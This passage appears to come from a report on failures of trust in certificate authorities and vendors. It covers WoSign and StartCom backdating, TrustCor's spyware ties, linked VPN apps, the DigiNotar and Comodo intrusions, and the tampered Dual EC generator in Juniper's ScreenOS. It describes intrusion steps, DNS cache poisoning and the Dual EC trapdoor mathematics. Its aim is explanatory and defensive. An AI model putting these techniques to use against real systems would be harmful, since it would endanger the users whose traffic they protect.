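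Certificate Transparency, which Google invented, provides independent evidence of when a certificate was issued. Before signing the final certificate, the CA sends its contents to a public log, which returns a signed timestamp that the CA can put inside the certificate. The CA cannot forge the log's signature, and it cannot add a timestamp later because any change to a finished certificate invalidates the CA's own signature.

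WoSign's certificate for my.xbniao.com shows how the check works. WoSign gave it a start date of 20 December 2015, 07:48 GMT, but the certificate contains a log timestamp of 18 January 2016, 05:33 GMT. WoSign must have signed the certificate after receiving that timestamp, so it had backdated the certificate by almost 29 days, to before the deadline.

Only six certificates had timestamps that exposed them in this way. Three of the timestamps were from January 2016. The other three were from 31 December 2015, so WoSign had backdated those certificates too, but Mozilla noted that they did not evade the ban. Such long delays were unusual for WoSign. Among the 898 certificates of the same class that it had issued with embedded timestamps, only these six had a gap of more than 51 hours between the date on the certificate and the timestamp.

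The evidence for the rest was circumstantial but strong. Mozilla found 62 suspicious SHA-1 certificates, including the six and Computest's two, all with a start date of Sunday 20 December 2015, China time. WoSign's staff seem to have issued this type of certificate by hand, because nearly all the other examples date from office hours, with a dip at lunchtime, whereas the 62 were scattered over the full 24 hours.

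WoSign worked from a slightly longer list of 64 and conceded eight, the six with timestamps and Computest's two, which it blamed on software bugs. It defended the other 56 as genuine December orders. It said its system had signed the six before the deadline, but the orders had then stalled over payment or paperwork. That cannot fully explain the three with January timestamps, because the final signature must be later than the timestamp it covers.

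The same date then appeared on a StartCom certificate. Payment companies had trouble giving up SHA-1 because of their old equipment, and browser makers let some of them apply publicly for exceptions. Tyro, an Australian payment processor, had a SHA-1 certificate from another CA that expired on 7 June 2016. The next day a new SHA-1 certificate for Tyro, issued by StartCom, appeared in a public log. Its start date was 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was down for the upgrade. In the discussion under *WoSign and StartCom* (Markham, 2016), Nick Lamb pointed to what seemed to be a notice from Tyro, sent shortly before the old certificate expired, warning customers that the new certificate would not work on older Windows XP machines. Rob Stradling of the rival CA Comodo inferred that StartCom's certificate did not exist when the notice was sent, because Tyro would hardly have sent it if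 it had held a SHA-1 replacement since December.

Mozilla judged that StartCom had used WoSign's system to backdate the Tyro certificate. If so, seven months after WoSign bought it, StartCom was breaking the same rule as its owner in the same way, even though it had its own name and browsers listed it as a separate CA.

### Sanctions

Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject certificates from either CA with a start date after 21 October 2016. Google set the same cut-off for Chrome and later phased out the older certificates. The two CAs could evade the cut-off by backdating certificates, as they had done before, so Mozilla threatened to drop them immediately if it found any more backdating.

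Mozilla also stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young Hong Kong, WoSign's auditor. In the thread on *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (Wilson, 2016), Markham clarified that the ban was permanent and worldwide but applied only to the Hong Kong branch. In early 2015 WoSign broke the rules by putting an advertisement into 15,211 certificates, which the auditor missed and Google noticed. The next audit report also omitted the bug behind the GitHub certificate. WoSign argued that such faults were too technical for auditors to find. Mozilla replied that a CA must disclose its problems to the auditor, not leave the auditor to discover them. That is reasonable, but an auditor who depends on the client's disclosures is unlikely to discover an owner the client wants to hide.

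Mozilla offered StartCom an earlier return than WoSign if StartCom could prove that WoSign controlled neither its staff nor its code. This condition did not address Qihoo 360. Sleevi (2016), in *StartCom & Qihoo Incidents*, asked whether to treat StartCom as independent, as Qihoo's subsidiary or as WoSign's, and found little reassurance in any of these options. StartCom had broken issuance rules for years before the sale, and Qihoo had once disguised its browser as a critical Windows update. Nigg replied that most of StartCom's old faults were minor and that it had dealt with them properly. Other participants accused Qihoo of working on China's internet censorship system, which its chief security officer, Tan Xiaosheng, denied. Tan later became chairman of StartCom, which closed at the start of 2018.

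### TrustCor and the spyware maker

TrustCor, a CA founded in Panama, lost its place in Firefox because of its connections. Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary and Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley, had been studying spyware inside Android apps. It came as a software development kit, ready-made code that developers add to their own apps, and a company called Measurement Systems distributed it. In November 2022 the two researchers described on Mozilla's mailing list how this company was linked to TrustCor. Mozilla (2022) picked out the main points:

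- Measurement Systems and TrustCor had identical corporate officers.
- A company called Vostrom Holdings had registered internet domains for both.
- A test version of MsgSafe, TrustCor's encrypted email app, contained the spyware. It was the only known copy in which nobody had scrambled the code to disguise what it did.

The researchers also reported that Vostrom did business as Packet Forensics, which sells equipment for lawful interception (tapping communications under a legal order). The person who registered Measurement Systems in Virginia had the same home address as an officer of a Packet Forensics company, and nearly the same name. A CA would be valuable to such a company because a false certificate lets an eavesdropper impersonate a website on an encrypted connection.

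TrustCor denied having any business relationship, shared officers or shared owners with either company. It said that it and Measurement Systems had once had a group of investment funds in common, that its employees had learned this only recently, and that the group had dissolved in mid-2021. It also said that ownership was passing to the employees, though a founder's death had slowed the paperwork, and that an "exclusion agreement" had always kept shareholders away from the CA. According to TrustCor, the Vostrom registration was left over from an email product it had bought, and outside developers had probably put the spyware into a test app that hardly anyone but TrustCor's own employees used.

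Some of these answers helped Mozilla's case. Its decision at the end of November listed three points that TrustCor had not disputed. TrustCor and Measurement Systems had shared officers until at least 2021. TrustCor's chief financial officer had also been an officer of the companies that owned both. A developer whom TrustCor hired had access to the spyware's readable source code and could change the MsgSafe app. The list does not include a link to Packet Forensics, for which the evidence is weaker and consists mostly of domain records and a shared address.

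Neither Mozilla nor Google found any certificates that TrustCor had issued improperly. Mozilla still stopped trusting its certificates dated after 30 November 2022 and planned to remove TrustCor once the existing ones expired.

### Removal without a bad certificate

TrustCor protested that nobody had accused it of breaking a rule. It argued that if a common investor were enough to link two companies, most businesses and even most CAs would come under suspicion. A participant in the Qihoo discussion had made the same objection six years earlier, predicting that if a browser investigated the shady business of every parent company, its certificate store would be "a pretty lonely place". Judging a CA by suspected ownership may also be unfair, because a company cannot easily prove that nobody secretly controls it.

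On the other hand, a clean record is weak evidence of good intentions, because an owner who wanted a CA for spying would have every reason to keep its record clean until it needed a false certificate. The exclusion agreement was also private, and no outsider could observe how it operated. Removing TrustCor did little harm to users. Google found that most of TrustCor's certificates covered addresses under a handful of domains, and that only about 35 percent of the names in them were publicly reachable. TrustCor explained that many of the names belonged to home devices that were not always online.

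TrustCor had cited MsgSafe as a main reason for Mozilla to keep it in the root program. MsgSafe advertised that it could not read its users' email, but its web version sent messages to the company's servers in a form the servers could read. Another version of the product contained spyware. The false claim and the spyware gave Mozilla grounds to doubt the company's word on everything else, so Mozilla did not have to decide whether ownership alone was enough reason to distrust TrustCor.

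Removing TrustCor was justified as a precaution. A root program does not have to prove guilt before it withdraws trust, and the possible harm of keeping TrustCor was much greater than the harm of removing it. But TrustCor is poor evidence of how often CAs come under covert control, since nobody has shown that an outsider ever directed its certificate business. WoSign and StartCom are a much firmer case, because they had the same owner, used the same issuing system and committed the same kind of misconduct.

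### Secret families of VPN apps

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's internet traffic through the provider's servers, so the user must trust the provider not to spy on it. In *Hidden Links* (2025), Mixon-Baca, Knockel and Crandall looked for VPN providers that appear separate but share an operator. They started with the 100 most downloaded VPN apps and kept the 50 whose providers were based outside the United States, giving priority to those in Singapore, where earlier researchers had found deceptive companies. From these they picked 13 suspicious providers with 21 apps for close study.

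They compared business filings and took the apps' code apart. Ten of the 13 had addresses in China in their records, although they supposedly operated from Singapore. Similar code is not proof of a common owner, since two companies can hire the same programmer without knowing it, so the researchers also looked for shared servers. Ten providers fell into three families:

| Family | Providers | Best evidence of a common operator |
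|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | One password, taken from an app, worked on the servers of all three |
| B | 5 | The apps used the same set of servers, and a shared file named all of them |
| C | 2 | The same unusual protocol, and a code library found in no other product |

Family A is the most convincing case. The password was built into the app, so the researchers could extract it and log in to servers that supposedly belonged to competitors. Building in the password was also a serious security flaw, because anyone who extracted it could decrypt other customers' traffic. Families A and B both had this flaw and together account for more than 700 million downloads from Google's app store. That figure is the sum of the store's rounded minimums. It counts downloads, so the number of people is probably smaller.

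The study's tests show who shares servers, but not who ultimately owns them. It relies for ownership on an earlier investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, which used merger and acquisition records to trace Family A to Qihoo 360, the company behind WoSign and StartCom.

At least ten of the 50 providers on the researchers' list, or one in five, secretly shared an owner with another provider. This is not a fair estimate for VPN providers in general, because of the emphasis on Singapore. It could also be too low for the list, since the researchers did not examine 37 of the providers closely. They were puzzled that someone had set up separate companies and then used the same code, passwords and servers for all of them. Their best guess was that it saved money. A more careful owner could have paid for separate systems, and the server test would then have found nothing.

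## One intruder in several certificate authorities: DigiNotar and Comodo

The VPN providers in Family A shared a password because the same people ran their servers. Shared administration can also help an outsider. DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries, ran eight certificate servers for different groups of customers, including the Dutch state, the bar association and a payment company. In the summer of 2011 an intruder obtained an administrator's login that worked on all eight. The same intruder had probably misused another CA, Comodo, three months earlier.

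In *Black Tulip*, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the DigiNotar break-in for the Dutch security company Fox-IT. They use "intruder" without claiming that only one person was involved.

### Through 24 network segments

DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, and a firewall blocked any connection between them that its rules did not allow. The public web servers were in an outer segment, and the certificate servers were in a protected segment that nobody could reach directly from the internet. To enter the room with the certificate servers, employees had to pass through a pair of interlocking doors, enter a PIN and scan their hand.

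The intruder got there over the network in five steps:

1. On 17 June the intruder entered two web servers through known flaws in outdated software, and left scripts there for moving files in and out.
2. The same day the intruder went from a web server to a database in the office segment. The firewall permitted the connection, and a settings file on the web server contained a password for the database. It was the username followed by "12345!".
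3. By 29 June the intruder was scanning other segments and setting up remote-control connections to office machines.
4. On 1 July, shortly after one in the morning, a workstation inside the protected segment began to scan its neighbours. About a day later the intruder was using an administrator's account on the certificate servers.
5. On 10 July, after eight days of experiments with the certificate software, the intruder produced the first rogue certificate. It was for Google.

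The segments slowed the intruder down but could not stop someone who used permitted routes. The firewall had 156 rules, many of them exceptions that let traffic pass between segments. It blocked attempts to take control of office machines from outside, so the intruder ran a program on an office machine that connected outward to a web server, using the port that normally carries encrypted web traffic. The firewall allowed this connection, and the intruder sent the remote-control session back through it. Another connection of the same kind ran from the web servers to a computer abroad.

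Hoogstraaten and colleagues did not establish how the intruder crossed into the protected segment, because nobody examined the workstation where the first signs appeared. The firewall had recorded much of the rest of the intrusion, but its log grew by up to two million entries a day. DigiNotar had left its intrusion alarm on default settings in front of the firewall, where it produced many false alarms.

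The intruder also bypassed a two-person rule. Two employees normally had to approve a request before it went to a certificate server, which then signed it automatically. But the server did not check for these approvals, and it signed requests that lacked them. The intruder therefore needed no accomplices, unlike the forger in Shamir's example of a company cheque.

### Eight servers with the same administrators

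Each of the eight servers managed several certificate authorities. DigiNotar owned some of these and ran others for customers such as the electricity company TenneT and the national organisation of notaries. The authorities had different names, signing keys and users.

The servers had almost everything else in common, including their network segment, their administrators and their Windows domain, a group of machines that accept the same administrator accounts. In Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Prins (2011) found that a single username and password gave access to all the servers, and that the password was weak enough for a computer to guess. He also found no antivirus protection on the servers Fox-IT examined.

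The final report says that the intruder compromised all eight servers, but its detailed list names only six, omitting the bar association's server and a test server. Both were in the same domain, so the intruder could have taken them over with the same login, but may not have. The logs show rogue certificates from two servers, 446 from one and 85 from the other.

DigiNotar openly ran all eight servers, so this was not a joint compromise of independent parties, but it is a good example of a common cause. One password gave access to every machine, so keeping separate keys on separate machines gave the customers little protection from each other's compromises.

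### Logs on the compromised machine

Each certificate server kept its log on its own disk, where the intruder had full administrative rights and deleted records. A missing entry is therefore no evidence that the server didn't issue a rogue certificate. An entry for a Google certificate that DigiNotar never ordered is still fairly good evidence that the server issued one, since an intruder has little reason to invent it.

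The certificate software signed blocks of its log so that later changes could be detected. All but two of the log files passed this check. Passing meant that nobody had altered the entries in a file, not that the file was complete. On the server that issued government certificates, someone, presumably the intruder, switched the log off for eight hours on the night of 2 July. Hoogstraaten and colleagues also describe how an intruder could have left no gap, by copying the database and logs, issuing certificates, and then restoring the old copies. They did not find that this had happened, but they could not rule it out.

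The intruder may have issued more than the 531 obviously rogue certificates listed in the logs. Investigators found only 333 of the certificates themselves, and the logs did not record serial numbers, which a CA needs to revoke a certificate. The databases also contained 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate, two of them on the government server, though software errors or abandoned requests may explain some of these. The investigators had picked out the 531 by their odd names, such as www.cia.gov, so they would have missed a rogue certificate with an ordinary name.

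More useful evidence came from other machines. The firewall stored its log on a separate management server, which let investigators date the intruder's movements. DigiNotar's certificates had no outside record like the public logs that exposed WoSign, and the software may have let the intruder copy the serial number and dates of a genuine certificate. So nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, including those DigiNotar had issued before the break-in.

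### The signing keys and the card in the vault

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data internally and never releases a key in readable form. To activate a key, an authorised employee had to insert a smartcard into the module and enter a PIN.

The module protected the keys against theft, and there is no evidence that the intruder copied any. Copying one was unnecessary because the intruder controlled the certificate server, and once a key was active, the module signed whatever that server sent it.

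Many keys seem to have been active all the time. A CA regularly publishes a signed list of the certificates it has revoked, and six of the eight servers produced these lists automatically, which required an active key. DigiNotar had no record of when employees had inserted or removed the cards, and the module erased its own log whenever it was switched off.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues excluded only one authority from the list of those that might have issued rogue certificates. This was the authority for CCV, a company whose certificates secured card payments in shops. The intruder had been on the CCV server and had installed a password-cracking tool there, but the module could not sign without the authority's smartcard, which DigiNotar said had been in a vault throughout the break-in.

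This suggests that a key can survive the complete takeover of the computer that uses it, if activating the key requires a physical act. But the evidence is thin. It is one case, and it depends on the word of a company with no card records, although the CCV server's log shows no activity in the period and the server produced no automatic lists. The intruder may also never have wanted a CCV certificate, since the known rogue certificates were mostly for email, social networks and other CAs.

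A vault also does not protect a key while it is in use. The investigators point out that an intruder who controls a server could wait until an employee activates the key for ordinary work and then submit their own requests. A weight custodian would face this problem if its share had to be online whenever someone ran the model.

### Intercepting Gmail in Iran

The 531 certificates covered 53 names. They included 26 for all of Google's sites together, 22 for Skype and 14 for the anonymity network Tor. The intruder issued some of them, including one for Yahoo's login page, through the notaries' own authority.

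One of the Google certificates did most of the known damage. DigiNotar revoked the rogue certificates it found in July, without telling the public, but this one was missing from the company's records and so stayed valid for another month. Its serial number survived only in a deleted database file.

To use the rogue certificate, the attacker had to direct people to a fake Google server. Computers look up a website's numerical address through a name server, which temporarily stores the answers it receives. The attacker probably flooded name servers in Iran with forged answers until they stored the fake server's address, a method called cache poisoning. Browsers then connected to that server, received the rogue certificate and accepted it as Google's. Only Chrome, which checked Google's certificates more strictly, gave a warning.

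The attacker could then collect passwords or the cookies that keep a user logged in. With a cookie, the attacker could open the victim's mailbox directly, read old messages and reset the passwords of other accounts, such as Facebook or Twitter. It is not known whether the false servers passed the traffic on to Google or just showed a fake login page.

The scale is known because many browsers ask the issuing CA whether a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's status service answered "good" for any serial number that it had not revoked, even one it had no record of, as the technical standard prescribed. Between 30 July and 29 August it gave this answer 654,313 times for the Google certificate, to 298,140 different internet addresses. Iran accounted for 95 percent of the requests. Most of the others in a sample came from proxies, VPN servers and Tor, whose users may well have been in Iran too.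 (The 95 percent is a share of requests. Prins had earlier put Iran's share of the addresses at over 99 percent.)

The number of people is uncertain, because several users can share one address, one user can have several, and some older browsers never sent requests. The cache-poisoning explanation is an inference. It would explain why the number of requests rose and fell suddenly, as forged entries spread and expired. It would also explain why people using VPNs and Tor were affected, since their computers may still have used a local name server to look up Google's address.

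On 1 September, DigiNotar followed Fox-IT's advice and reversed the rule, so that its status service returned "revoked" for every serial number not in its records.

### The link to Comodo

Comodo lost much less. Like many CAs, it let partner companies check applicants on its behalf. On 15 March 2011 an attacker took over one partner's account and ordered nine certificates for Google, Yahoo, Skype and other names. According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), an internal check caught this almost immediately, and Comodo revoked all nine. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) adds that the attacker never reached its own certificate systems or keys. The attack came mainly from an address in Tehran, and Comodo concluded that a state was probably behind it.

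Several pieces of evidence, of varying strength, connect the two cases. The best known is the Persian phrase "Janam Fadaye Rahbar", roughly "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". Fox-IT found it in a script on a DigiNotar server, and it had also appeared in a message from the self-declared Comodo hacker. The phrase is weak evidence by itself, because The Hacker News' *Comodo Hacker* (2011) had published the message in March and anyone could have copied the phrase from it. The overlap in targets is weak evidence too, because the list of Comodo's nine certificates was also public.

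The evidence from September is more convincing. F-Secure (2011), a Finnish security company, had been watching the account on the text-sharing site Pastebin where "ComodoHacker" had posted in March. Its user now claimed the DigiNotar break-in as well. The hacker published a purported DigiNotar administrator password and, as Hoogstraaten and colleagues note, signed a small program with the rogue Google certificate. Signing it required the certificate's private key, so the hacker either was the intruder or had obtained the key from the intruder.

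The same person or group was therefore probably responsible for both breaches. Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure thought so too, according to Computerworld's *Comodo hacker claims credit for DigiNotar attack*, but he called it a mystery how anyone got from false certificates to intercepting Iranians' communications on such a scale. The hacker may have worked for the people who ran the interception or given them the certificates.

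The hacker also claimed to have access to other CAs, but there is much less evidence for these claims. McMillan (2011), in *Comodo hacker claims another certificate authority*, reported one in March that came with no details or proof. In September the hacker claimed to still have access to four more "high profile" CAs, but GMA Network quotes only one name, GlobalSign. GlobalSign stopped issuing certificates and hired Fox-IT. In a December statement, reprinted in Dark Reading's *GlobalSign* (2011), the company admitted a breach of one web server outside the certificate system and said it had found no rogue certificates. If GlobalSign's account is right, the hacker had apparently exaggerated a real but minor break-in.

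The hacker described the attack on StartCom, which WoSign later secretly bought, as a failure. The hacker claimed to have reached StartCom's hardware module, but said someone at the company happened to be sitting in front of it to approve signatures. If true, this would be a second case of a manual step protecting a key, but the hacker is the only source.

So one actor probably obtained false certificates through two CAs within four months, but nobody has shown that the actor controlled both at once. If custodians each held a share of a secret, a gap between thefts would protect the secret only if they renewed their shares during it.

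### The Dutch government and the end of DigiNotar

DigiNotar's government certificates secured services such as citizen login, vehicle registration and the land registry. On 2 September Fox-IT's first results indicated that the intruder had been on the server that issued those certificates. The interior minister held an emergency press conference in the middle of that night, according to the journal article *DigiNotar* (2013). The government withdrew its trust in the company and took over its operations. Most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar then stopped doing so.

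Nobody ever found a rogue government certificate, but the government acted because the server's logs could not rule one out. In a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, one member called the affair the biggest publicly known computer problem in the Dutch government's history.

Replacing the certificates took much longer than withdrawing trust. DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September. Most of the company's other certificates were revoked on 1 November, but those for the tax administration stayed valid because the tax administration had taken extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk. Fox-IT could not copy two of the machines it wanted to examine because the tax administration could not do without them. A government that depends on a single supplier may have to keep using it for weeks after learning that an intruder has broken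 in.

DigiNotar lasted about three weeks after the Google certificate became public. The telecommunications regulator ended its registration for legally binding signatures on 14 September, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt on 20 September. DigiNotar's American parent, VASCO (2011), estimated its losses at $3.3 million to $4.8 million, not counting any claims for damages. Comodo, which had alerted the browser makers straight away, stayed in business.

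## An altered constant in a vendor's code: Juniper and Dual EC

An intruder who alters a supplier's software can reach all of its customers without breaking into any of them. In 2012 someone changed a constant in the source code of Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, and Juniper delivered the change to its customers in ordinary updates. Whoever chose the new constant could then probably decrypt connections to Juniper's NetScreen devices, which combined a firewall with a VPN. Juniper announced the tampering in December 2015, after an internal code review.

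The constant belonged to Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA. Many cryptographers believe that the NSA built a back door into it, a hidden way around the encryption. If someone already had such access to Juniper's devices, the intruder took it over by changing the constant.

### Why predictable random numbers break encryption

Two devices that set up an encrypted connection need a key that no eavesdropper can guess, so each starts by picking a large random number. Physical sources of randomness are too slow to supply all the numbers needed, so most software uses a pseudorandom generator, which keeps a small secret number called the state. At each step it calculates an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Someone who learns the state can do the same calculations and predict every later output, including future keys, without breaking the encryption.

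Eavesdroppers can see some of the generator's output but not its state. NetScreen devices set up VPN connections with the Internet Key Exchange (IKE) protocol, in which each side openly sends a nonce, a random number that makes the session unique. If the same generator produces both the nonces and the secret keys, nobody should be able to work out its state from a nonce. Dual EC meets this requirement only if nobody knows a certain number.

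### The hidden number in Dual EC

Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation. Two points can be added by a set rule to get a third, and *sP* means the point *P* added to itself *s* times. Calculating *sP* is quick, but finding *s* from *P* and *sP* is so slow on a well-chosen curve that no known computer could do it.

The generator has two public points, *P* and *Q*, and a secret state *s*. If x( ) stands for the first coordinate of a point, each step consists of two calculations:

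output = x(*sQ*)

next state = x(*sP*)

Now suppose that someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. They see the output, reconstruct the point *sQ* from it, and multiply that point by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The first coordinate of *sP* is the next state, so one output is enough to predict all the later ones.

A small version with ordinary numbers uses powers in place of multiples of a point, and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Let *Q* be 5 and *d* be 3. Then *P* is 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. If the state is 4, the output is 5⁴ = 625, which leaves 4. (The output equals the state only by coincidence.) The next state is 10⁴ = 10,000, which leaves 18. An eavesdropper who sees the output 4 and knows *d* can calculate 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, the same next state. They can then calculate the next output, 5¹⁸, which leaves 6, before the device produces it.

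Without *d*, the eavesdropper would have to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 4. This example has only 22 possibilities, but the curve in Juniper's devices has roughly 2²⁵⁶ points. Finding *d* from *P* and *Q* is just as hard. But whoever chooses the points can pick *d* first and calculate one point from the other, and nobody can tell from the points that they did so.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft drew public attention to this problem at a cryptography conference in 2007. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, also account for the 16 bits that the real generator drops from each 256-bit output. An attacker has to try all 65,536 ways of filling in those bits, about half of which correspond to points on the curve. For each point, the attacker calculates the state that would follow and checks whether it would produce the next two bytes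 of output. Shumow and Ferguson tested the attack with a *Q* of their own, and 32 bytes of output identified the state every time.

They objected that the official standard gave a value for *Q* without explaining where it came from, so users could not know whether the designer had kept *d*. They did not accuse anyone of planting a back door. They suggested dropping more bits from each output, or generating a new random *Q* for each copy of the generator.

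### How Dual EC became a standard

The official *Q* came from the NSA. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who had worked on the standard, gave his account in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a set of slides from December 2013. Years earlier, someone had raised the possibility of a back door in a committee that wrote standards for banks, but the members did not think it a real threat. They could have replaced the points with new ones from a procedure that anyone could check, but at least one vendor had already built the original points into a product, so they let implementers generate their own points instead. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody had used the checkable procedure to do so.

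Few outside experts took part at this stage. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) argues that the NSA avoided them by taking the algorithm first to ANSI, the American standards institute, and ISO, its international counterpart. ANSI membership costs too much for most universities, and only national standards bodies can join ISO. NIST then based its work on the ANSI and ISO drafts.

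The Canadian company Certicom also knew about the weakness. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* reports that Certicom applied in early 2005 for patents on exploiting the back door and on preventing its use, and that the NSA knew of the back door by that year at the latest. The patent application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST issued the standard, but Certicom never publicised it.

NIST approved Dual EC as one of four generators, although it was far slower than the others and researchers had found a slight bias in its output. When NIST asked about a back door, the NSA replied that implementers could choose their own points. The NSA also said it needed the standard to certify devices that already used Dual EC. Kostyuk and Landau point out that NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the algorithm, and found none, when it should have asked whether someone could have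 corrupted it.

In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which suggested that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using Dual EC that month and removed it from the standard in 2014. Kelsey (2015) said in a talk, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, that NIST had had many reasons to reject or modify the algorithm but instead "left it in."

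### Five changes in ScreenOS 6.2

Dual EC makes a product easy to attack only if an eavesdropper can see nearly all of one output and the generator then produces something worth predicting. NetScreen devices began to meet both conditions in October 2008, when Juniper released version 6.2 of their operating system, ScreenOS.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, worked this out from dozens of ScreenOS releases. They did not have Juniper's source code, so they reconstructed the program's logic from the files that customers install. Version 6.1 had used an older generator called X9.31, and gave it a fresh random starting point (a "reseed") after every 10,000 requests. Version 6.2 made five relevant changes:

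1. Dual EC, with a *Q* that Juniper had chosen itself, now supplied the starting points for X9.31.
2. The software reseeded X9.31 at every request.
3. The routine that produced random numbers and the routine that reseeded X9.31 now shared a loop counter and a storage area.
4. The nonces grew from 20 bytes to 32.
5. The device began to prepare nonces in advance and keep them in a queue.

The first four together allowed anyone who knew the *d* for Juniper's *Q* to decrypt VPN traffic just by listening, and the attack needed all four. The longer nonce, for instance, was needed because the attacker had to see at least about 26 bytes of a point's 32-byte coordinate. A 20-byte nonce would have left 12 bytes to guess, or 2⁹⁶ possibilities. Most IKE devices on the internet used 20-byte nonces, and Checkoway and colleagues knew of no security advantage in longer ones.

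The queue made the attack easier. An eavesdropper can use a nonce to calculate the generator's later outputs but not its earlier ones, so the nonce has to be generated before the secret key. Although the code for setting up a connection appears to generate the key first, the device filled its queue of nonces before its queues of keys. In a simple configuration, the first connection after start-up used the first random value as its nonce and the fifth as its secret key. The eavesdropper could therefore decrypt that connection using only the traffic it contained. Without the queue, they would also have had to record an earlier connection to the same device.

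### The loop that never ran

Juniper thought that X9.31 protected its customers. Dual EC was only supposed to feed X9.31, whose output would not reveal Dual EC's state. The third change defeated this safeguard. Each time another part of ScreenOS asked for random bytes, the software did the following:

1. It set the loop counter to 0.
2. It obtained 32 bytes from Dual EC and put them in the storage area.
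3. It copied them into X9.31 as a new starting point, and set the counter to 32 in the process.
4. It started a loop that was supposed to overwrite the storage area with output from X9.31, eight bytes at a time, for as long as the counter was below 32.
5. It handed over the contents of the storage area.

The counter was already at 32 when the loop began, so the loop did not run. The storage area still held the 32 bytes from Dual EC, and the device sent them as a nonce. In version 6.1, the loop had its own counter, which the reseeding routine could not change.

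The fault is hard to see because each routine looks reasonable by itself. Several experienced researchers suspected a bug in this code but missed it until Willem Pinckaers pointed it out on Twitter.

It is not known whether anyone planned this. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues called the combination a "perfect storm" in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, an earlier version of the study. As far as they could tell, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. One release contained everything the attack required, which is suspicious, but the changes were not entirely separate decisions. For example, the generator's output grew from 20 bytes at a time in version 6.1 to 32 in version 6.2, which may be why the nonces became longer. Preparing nonces in advance also made connections faster. Juniper's internal records might settle the question, but the company has not released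 them.

### A new Q in 2012

The intruder in 2012 needed to change very little. Some time before the releases of August and September that year, the intruder replaced the x-coordinate of Juniper's *Q* in the source code. ScreenOS tested itself by running Dual EC on fixed inputs and comparing the result with a stored answer, so the intruder also replaced the stored answer, and the altered generator passed the test.

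Anyone who knew the *d* for Juniper's *Q* could no longer decrypt the traffic, and the intruder presumably now could. Members of Congress later wrote, in a letter quoted in FCW's *Lawmakers press NSA for answers about Juniper hack from 2015* (2021), that the hackers had "changed the key to the pre-existing backdoor". This describes the mechanism fairly, but nobody has shown that anyone held the original key.

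A second alteration added a master password that let intruders log in to the devices as administrators. Checkoway and colleagues found it in a release from April 2013 and thought it unrelated to the change of *Q*. It was a much cruder back door, since anyone who found the password in the software could use it, whereas the new *Q* was useless without the matching *d*, even to someone who knew exactly what the intruder had changed.

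To test the attack in practice, the researchers bought a Juniper Secure Services Gateway 550M, a NetScreen-type device. They did not know the *d* for the intruder's *Q*, so they generated their own pair. They put their *Q* into the device's software, adjusted the self-test and the checksum, and installed the modified software. The device had no certificate for checking signatures, so it accepted the software without a valid signature from Juniper.

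They then set up three VPN connections with different versions of IKE and different authentication methods, and decrypted each one using only its own recorded traffic. Under the older version of IKE, a strong password shared in advance would still have protected a connection. One rarely used form of authentication in that version, which encrypts the nonces, would have stopped the attack completely, but the newer version gave no such protection.

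The experiment proves that someone with the right *d* could read the traffic, but not that the intruder ever did. Juniper warned customers that they had no way to tell whether their traffic had been read. An eavesdropper only has to record traffic somewhere along its route, which leaves no trace on the device. As of 2021, no victim other than Juniper had been publicly identified.

In December 2015, Juniper first repaired the code by restoring its original *Q*. This shut out the intruder, but as in 2008, whoever knew Juniper's own *d*, if anyone did, could decrypt the traffic. The company did not promise to remove Dual EC until after the press had reported the researchers' findings.

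Juniper Networks (2020) told Senator Ron Wyden in a letter that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by Dual EC. Matthew Green, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop (*After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*) that this was technically true, because the hackers had not used Dual EC to get into Juniper's network. But Dual EC made their work much easier once they were inside. To add a comparable back door to a product that didn't already have one, they would have had to rewrite several parts of the software and risk being noticed.

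### Four checks that were not independent

Four safeguards failed to protect the random numbers in ScreenOS, though not all for the same reason. In 2012, a cautious customer could have cited each as a separate reason to trust those numbers: NIST had approved the algorithm, Juniper's engineers had reviewed and adopted it, an accredited laboratory had certified the product, and a second generator was supposed to process the output.

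NIST's approval depended heavily on the NSA. A 1987 law directed NIST to draw on the NSA's technical advice when writing standards. After the Snowden leaks, NIST's advisory committee reviewed the process with a panel of outside experts. According to The Register (2014), the committee found that NIST had too few qualified staff to spot the weaknesses in Dual EC. It concluded that NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice but had to be able to "reject it when warranted".

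Juniper in turn relied on NIST, as it said in its letter to Wyden. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reported that Juniper's engineers had known about the suspected back door but went ahead because NIST had validated the algorithm. The assurances from NIST and Juniper therefore both rested on the NSA's, so a single assurance was counted three times.

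The laboratory had a better chance of finding the problem. It tested the product against NIST's standards, and such testing includes running the algorithm on known inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. This kind of test can't detect a back door in the algorithm's design, because a faithful copy gives the expected answers. But the laboratory certified ScreenOS as using X9.31 and failed to notice that X9.31 never ran. This was an ordinary oversight, not a result of trusting the NSA.

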